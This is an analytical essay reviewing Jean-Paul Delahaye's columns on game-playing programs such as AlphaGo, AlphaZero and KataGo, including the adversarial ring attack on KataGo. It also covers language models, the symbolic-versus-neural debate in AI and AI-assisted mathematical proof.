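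During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search. The search used the move-predicting network to choose which moves to try first. The program judged a new position by averaging the second network's estimate with the result of a quickly played game, according to DeepMind's original paper, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs.

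In October 2015, three months after Delahaye's column, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In his part of *IA : Enjeux scientifiques, sociaux et environnementaux et défis pour l'éducation*, a presentation with Agrebi and Durand, Delahaye calls AlphaGo the first program to beat a professional on a full board without a handicap. That is a more modest achievement than superhuman play. Fan Hui ranked only around 600th or 700th in the world, and Cauwet and Teytaud report that AlphaGo's developers thought this version would have lost to Lee Sedol, one of the best players.

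In March 2016 an improved version of AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. Abiteboul and Cazenave (2016) report that it then stood fourth in the world rankings, ahead of Lee. Having lost a game and ranking only fourth, AlphaGo still fell short of Delahaye's definition, but it soon met it. Around the start of 2017, a stronger version called AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, and in May it beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0.

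### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used no human games. Its single network gave a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 for the position. When the search reached a new position, it used this value instead of the result of a random game.

The move probabilities guide the search through a modified version of UCT, which Franco gives as:

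average result + √2 × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability that the network assigns to the move. Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times without trying two of the moves. If the network gives one of them a probability of 30%, the second term adds 4.2 to its score. If it gives the other 0.1%, the term adds only 0.014. After the search has tried the first move 20 times, the term adds only 0.2 to that move's score, and the move's results so far count for more.

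The network starts with random weights, so its first games are very poor. It improves because the search usually chooses better moves than the network would suggest alone. For each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 rounds of search and recorded how often it had tried each option. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 40% of its rounds on it, training moved the network's probability towards 40%. Training also adjusted the value output to match the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Franco attributes this cycle to AlphaZero, with a new network after every 25,000 games, but that figure applies to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero, the version for several games, updated its network continuously.

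DeepMind published the results in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) and, for AlphaZero, in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (2018):

| Program | Games against itself | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
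| AlphaZero, Go | 140 million | 13 days | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |

The training times were short only because the computers were extremely powerful. Grandi (2023), in *AlphaGo Zero, ou comment maitriser le go en 3 jours*, puts the cost of AlphaGo Zero's hardware at about 25 million euros. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate its games.

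Stockfish was one of the strongest conventional chess programs. EPFL records that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in an earlier 100-game match against it, but critics objected that Stockfish had played with unfavourable settings. The 1,000-game match met most of those objections. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 60,000, so AlphaZero's network made up for a search a thousand times smaller. AlphaZero still lost six games in the longer match, and if chess is a draw with perfect play, it must have made a mistake in each of them.

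In September 2025 Delahaye wrote that computers can now beat the best human players at chess and Go because of neural methods. This is accurate for Go, but chess programs had overtaken people years earlier with alpha-beta search and handwritten evaluation functions. Neural networks then made them even stronger.

### People beat KataGo

Delahaye warned in 2015 that programs might not stay superhuman, since people might catch up. The best test of this warning is KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019, based on AlphaZero's methods. It normally plays far better than any professional.

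Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo did not change, and the attacker could use its network to predict its replies. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker at ordinary Go.

Its main strategy exploits KataGo's tendency to misjudge stones connected in a ring. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo's network keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and losing so many stones usually loses the game. More search helps KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of the time when KataGo examined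 ten million positions per move.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong amateur player, learned this strategy by studying the attacker's games, then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. By Delahaye's definition, that version of KataGo was no longer superhuman, because a person could beat it regularly. But people had not caught up in the way Delahaye seems to have imagined, since Pelrine had not become better than KataGo at Go in general and a program had found the weakness. Polaris had the same problem in poker, where it beat strong players but was not hard to exploit.

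KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The extra training protected KataGo against the original attacker, but a newly trained one beat the repaired version in 91% of games. The researchers then alternated between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them. After several rounds, a new attacker still won 81% of games. Finally, they replaced the network with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board at once instead of building up from small neighbourhoods. An attacker beat that version in 78% of games. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

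## What Delahaye concludes about machine intelligence

Delahaye's columns on games mostly compare how well people and programs play. He discusses machine intelligence more directly in his January 2024 and September 2025 columns, which are mainly about language models. He credits neural networks with most of the recent progress in AI, but thinks they lack some strengths of programs built from explicit rules, and suggests that the two may have to be used together.

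### What winning a game shows

In his July 2015 column for Pour la Science, Delahaye criticises France's Cour de cassation for classifying poker as a game of chance. French law applies that label to paid games in which chance outweighs skill and intelligence. He objects that playing poker well takes both, and cites a study by Steven Levitt and Thomas Miles of the University of Chicago as decisive evidence. Yet the program Cepheus plays one form of poker almost perfectly by looking up stored probabilities. A machine may therefore not need intelligence to play a game that requires it of people, although Delahaye does not draw this conclusion.

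Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, argue that specific tasks such as chess are popular milestones but poor measures of intelligence or of progress in AI. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, then at a Swiss AI institute, proposed a much broader measure of intelligence. According to *The World of Intelligence* (2005), IBM's chess computer would get a very low score on it.

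Hutter and Legg's formula adds up a system's performance in every environment that a computer could generate, and gives each environment a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program. An environment with a K of 10 has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a K of 20 about a millionth. Chess is a single environment with fairly long rules, so even perfect play adds almost nothing to the total. The measure is more a definition than a usable test, because no general method exists for calculating K.

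### Could a program have a mind?

In January 1998, eight months after Deep Blue's victory, Delahaye published a column called *Le monde des machines* in Pour la Science. It explores the hypothesis, studied by the Brussels researcher Bruno Marchal, that human beings are digital machines. Delahaye imagines a patient in 2098, Mr Martin, whose doctor replaces his brain with an equivalent computer. Martin notices no change. The doctor then discovers that the old brain was healthy and puts it into an identical artificial body. This second Martin goes home and finds the first one there.

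The story assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts are organised, not on what they are made of. Delahaye finds this view natural. He writes that insisting only human biology can produce thought would be a return to vitalism, the old belief that living things need a special life force. Andler and Khamassi (2026) describe a related view, that intelligence is the product of certain information-processing systems. They give the example of a pocket calculator. Pressing 3, + and 5 makes it display 8, and this physical process counts as addition once we interpret the marks as numbers.

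Marchal takes the hypothesis much further. He considers a program that runs the simplest possible program for a second, then the two simplest for a second each, then the three simplest, and so on. If minds are programs, this program will eventually run every possible mind, one second at a time. Marchal also assumes that numbers and programs exist even if nothing physical embodies them. He concludes that minds do not need matter, and hopes to derive the laws of physics from the theory of computation. Delahaye thinks it is too early to judge, and points out that anyone who finds the conclusion incredible can reject one of the assumptions.

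Machine intelligence does not depend on a claim as strong as Marchal's conclusion. If functionalism is right, a machine could have a mind, but it does not follow that any existing machine has one. Delahaye's later doubts about language models concern what they can do and how reliably, and he never objects that they are made of the wrong material.

### Language models and what they owe to people

In January 2024 Delahaye asked whether people had finally put a broad intelligence into their machines. Without answering yes or no, he explained that a language model is a function that assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "The cat is playing with a", it might give "ball" 50%, "mouse" 33% and "rocket" 0.2%. Adding one word after another produces a text.

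To train the function, a computer gives it a fragment of text, compares its probabilities with the word that follows, and slightly adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. Developers then train it on dialogues, and people rank its answers so that further training can favour the ones they prefer. Meta's Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion words, roughly a thousand times Delahaye's upper estimate of what a person could encounter in a lifetime. People also intervened a million times in the ranking stage. Delahaye therefore remarks that this artificial intelligence owes a great deal to human intelligence.

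Delahaye also describes language models as black boxes because nobody fully understands how they work. Engineers improve them by trial and error and cannot say exactly which texts or adjustments produced an answer. Christophe Cerisara, an AI researcher Delahaye interviewed, replied that this was becoming less true because developers can have a model retrieve documents and base its answer on them. Retrieval helps trace a fact to its source but does not reveal how the network used the document.

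Delahaye tried several chatbots in 2023. They wrote stories and answered many factual questions well, but they often failed at elementary reasoning. One correctly stated that "A implies B" gives "not-B implies not-A", and that "not-not-A" means A, but could not combine the two rules, and another wrongly described 3¹⁰ as even.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had argued that a system can handle language without thinking, and that language models know very little about the physical world. Delahaye replies that this reassuring view suits LeCun's employer and that not all researchers share it, but he does not address the argument itself. He mentions the open letter of March 2023 in which Yoshua Bengio and other specialists called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

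One answer that Delahaye praises supports LeCun. He asked which would land first if dropped from the tenth floor, a feather pillow or a solid steel cube, each weighing 200 grams. The chatbot answered that they would land together, because all objects fall at the same speed without air resistance. Delahaye marks this as correct and adds that every system he tested got it right. But air resistance would slow the pillow much more than the cube, which would be only about three centimetres across, so the pillow would land well after it.

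### AlphaGo and the people behind it

When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, people in France already disagreed about how much credit humans deserve for what machines achieve. In *Go : une belle victoire... des informaticiens !*, Abiteboul and Cazenave (2016) call Lee's defeat a victory for humanity, because people did the research and wrote the software. They also admire Lee, who faced Google's money and processors alone and still won a game.

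Delfour (2016), in *Humiliation prométhéenne*, starts from the same imbalance and calls the match a deception. Delfour argues that Lee played alone against a large team of engineers and researchers, and all the players whose thirty million recorded moves were used to train AlphaGo. For Delfour, a real match would have been between two people, or between two teams of engineers with equivalent machines. Delfour sees the event as publicity for Google, meant to make people admire machines that will replace them at work.

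AlphaZero learned without any human games, which weakens this argument's point about data. That point was already open to the objection that Lee had also learned from other people's games. The imbalance in resources remains, because people designed the learning method and Google supplied thousands of processors. Abiteboul and Cazenave can still call the result a human achievement, but the achievement is now a learning procedure that produced knowledge of Go that none of its programmers had.

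Delfour also maintains that machine intelligence does not exist, because a machine never thinks and is not conscious of anything. No match could settle that question, and the claim conflicts with the functionalism that Delahaye favoured in 1998. The claim also depends on the definition of intelligence. Delfour attributes intelligence only to people and animals, whereas Dauchet (2023) counts even Darwinian evolution as a form of intelligence because it solves problems.

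Delahaye's remark about the debt to human intelligence fits language models much better than AlphaZero. A program can learn Go by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won. Language model developers needed so many human texts and rankings because there is no such rule for judging whether a paragraph is good.

### Symbolic and connectionist AI

In September 2025 Delahaye placed language models in the much older debate between connectionist and symbolic AI. Connectionist AI goes back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and tries to imitate the brain with networks of artificial neurons. Symbolic AI began in the 1950s and relies on explicit rules, symbols and algorithms written by people.

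At first only the symbolic approach produced significant results. These included theorem provers, translation software and the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules such as "if A and B, then C". By 1979 one of them, Stanford's MYCIN, matched the best specialists in bacterial infections. Delahaye counts Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov among the great successes of symbolic AI, and CNRS Le Journal's *Des machines enfin intelligentes ?* treats it as the high point of symbolic game programs. Neural methods then won at Go, where purely symbolic ones had failed, and overtook methods based on dictionaries and grammar rules in machine translation. Delahaye sees language models as a continuation of this shift.

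He adds that language models now pass the Turing test, according to experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. In a written conversation of a few minutes, people can no longer tell the machine from a human. Yet on 23 July 2025 ChatGPT told him that 1,234 × 567 was 700,578, when the correct answer is 699,678. When he pointed out the mistake, the chatbot admitted it and gave another wrong answer, 700,878.

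Both wrong answers have the right number of digits and the right last two digits. That is consistent with Delahaye's explanation that a language model predicts likely digits instead of calculating. But this is a single question, which he put to the chatbot through a free website that was not OpenAI's own, and he does not say which model answered.

John Loeber, an AI engineer in San Francisco, ran more systematic tests on GPT-4. Loeber asked it to add lists of 2 to 24 random whole numbers between 1 and 100, with 20 trials for each length. Beyond eight numbers, the share of correct answers fell sharply and soon reached zero. Loeber ran the same test with subtraction and multiplication.

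Part of the difficulty comes from how a model reads numbers. It divides text into tokens, pieces that may contain several digits. Suppose it cuts numbers into groups of three, starting from the left:

| Number | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 24,324 | 243, 24 | 24, 324 |
| 1,299,334 | 129, 933, 4 | 1, 299, 334 |

The groups in the right column line up for addition, unlike those in the middle column, because 324 and 334 are the last three digits of their numbers. Delahaye reports that this alignment helps, but that errors become common again beyond five or six digits. Researchers have also tried using one digit per token, labelling each digit with its position, and training on huge numbers of correct sums. Combining such methods produced systems that could add and multiply reliably up to about ten digits, but none that had mastered the general procedure.

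Delahaye's list of remedies leaves out the one that people use on paper, which is to write down the intermediate steps:

- 1,234 × 500 = 617,000
- 1,234 × 60 = 74,040
- 1,234 × 7 = 8,638

The three results add up to 699,678. A language model can also write out steps before it answers, an ability Cerisara had mentioned in the January 2024 column. This lets a network follow an explicit procedure without an outside calculator, so failing to answer in one go does not prove that it needs one.

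### The case for combining them

Delahaye considers it a more radical remedy to let the model call a separate calculating program, as Gemini and Claude do. He accepts that a model needs outside tools to find the date or a share price, and compares these tools to our senses, but a network could conceivably learn arithmetic alone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2020 that deep learning would eventually be able to do everything. Delahaye thinks this confidence has become rarer. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that only symbols can guarantee what networks produce.

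Marcus compares neural and symbolic AI to the two kinds of thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Neural AI would correspond to System 1, the fast, automatic thinking that lets us read a facial expression. Symbolic AI would correspond to System 2, the slow, deliberate thinking we need for a calculation.

Delahaye gives three advantages of symbolic AI. The first is that people can know exactly what knowledge a symbolic program contains, while the billions of parameters in a language model are very hard to interpret. This advantage may be limited, since programmers know every rule the checkers proof follows but players learn little from it.

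The second advantage is reliability. A programmer can find and correct a faulty rule, but Delahaye writes that nobody knows how to make an image generator draw reflections correctly. He had asked DALL-E for a woman looking at herself in a mirror, and the reflection was wrong. Developers could only show the system thousands of correct images, with no guarantee that this would work. KataGo's developers had the same trouble with its blind spot for rings of stones, which extra training never fully removed.

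Delahaye makes a mistake about energy, the third advantage. He writes that training language models uses about 1.5% of the world's electricity and that this share should double by 2030. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, however, gives about 1.5% as the share used by all data centres in 2024, including those that store files or stream video, and training language models accounts for only part of that. The expected doubling also refers to all data centres. Delahaye is still right that training large networks takes a great deal of electricity.

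Delahaye leaves open whether AI can do without the symbolic approach. The title of his column calls the association of the two "inevitable", but with a question mark.

### What the game programs add

Go is stronger evidence for combining symbolic and neural methods than Delahaye's brief account suggests. AlphaGo and AlphaZero both combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, an explicit procedure written by people, rather than replacing it. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero measured how much the search contributed. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network without search was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. A 400-point Elo lead means the stronger player is expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker one.

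Later work in chess showed that a network can play very well without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network on positions from ten million games. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. But the network learned from move scores produced by Stockfish, a program that does search.

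Combining neural networks with symbolic methods such as search does not guarantee reliability either. KataGo uses both, but it still lost most of its games against the ring attack because its search depends on the network's evaluation of positions. Chinook's search could instead rely on a database of proven results. A symbolic component makes a system more reliable when its results can override the network's.

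### Mathematical proof

Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. At the end of his September 2025 column, Delahaye acknowledged that generative AI had already helped to prove interesting theorems, but wrote that nobody knew whether progress from combining neural and symbolic methods would serve mathematical research. He added that generative AI was still far from replacing the established methods of automatic proof and proof checking.

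Google DeepMind (2024) had already presented one such combination in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*. Its program, AlphaProof, joins a language model to AlphaZero's learning method and writes its proofs in Lean, a language for proof assistants. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and the program needed up to three days for some of them.

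Olympiad problems already have solutions, so solving them does not show that an AI system is useful for research. In 2026, AI systems passed the harder test of proving open problems, in several cases with a proof checked in Lean. Delahaye's caution on this point is now out of date.

Delahaye's remarks on checking have held up better. AI has not replaced proof assistants, and AlphaProof depends on one, Lean. Lean is plainly symbolic AI, and it accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how plausible a neural network rates it, just as the rules of Go decide the winner regardless of what the players believe. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

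This division of labour fits Marcus's argument that symbolic methods can guarantee that what networks produce is correct, but it does not show that networks need symbolic help to find a proof. Google DeepMind reported in July 2025 that a version of Gemini had solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad in ordinary language, without a proof assistant.
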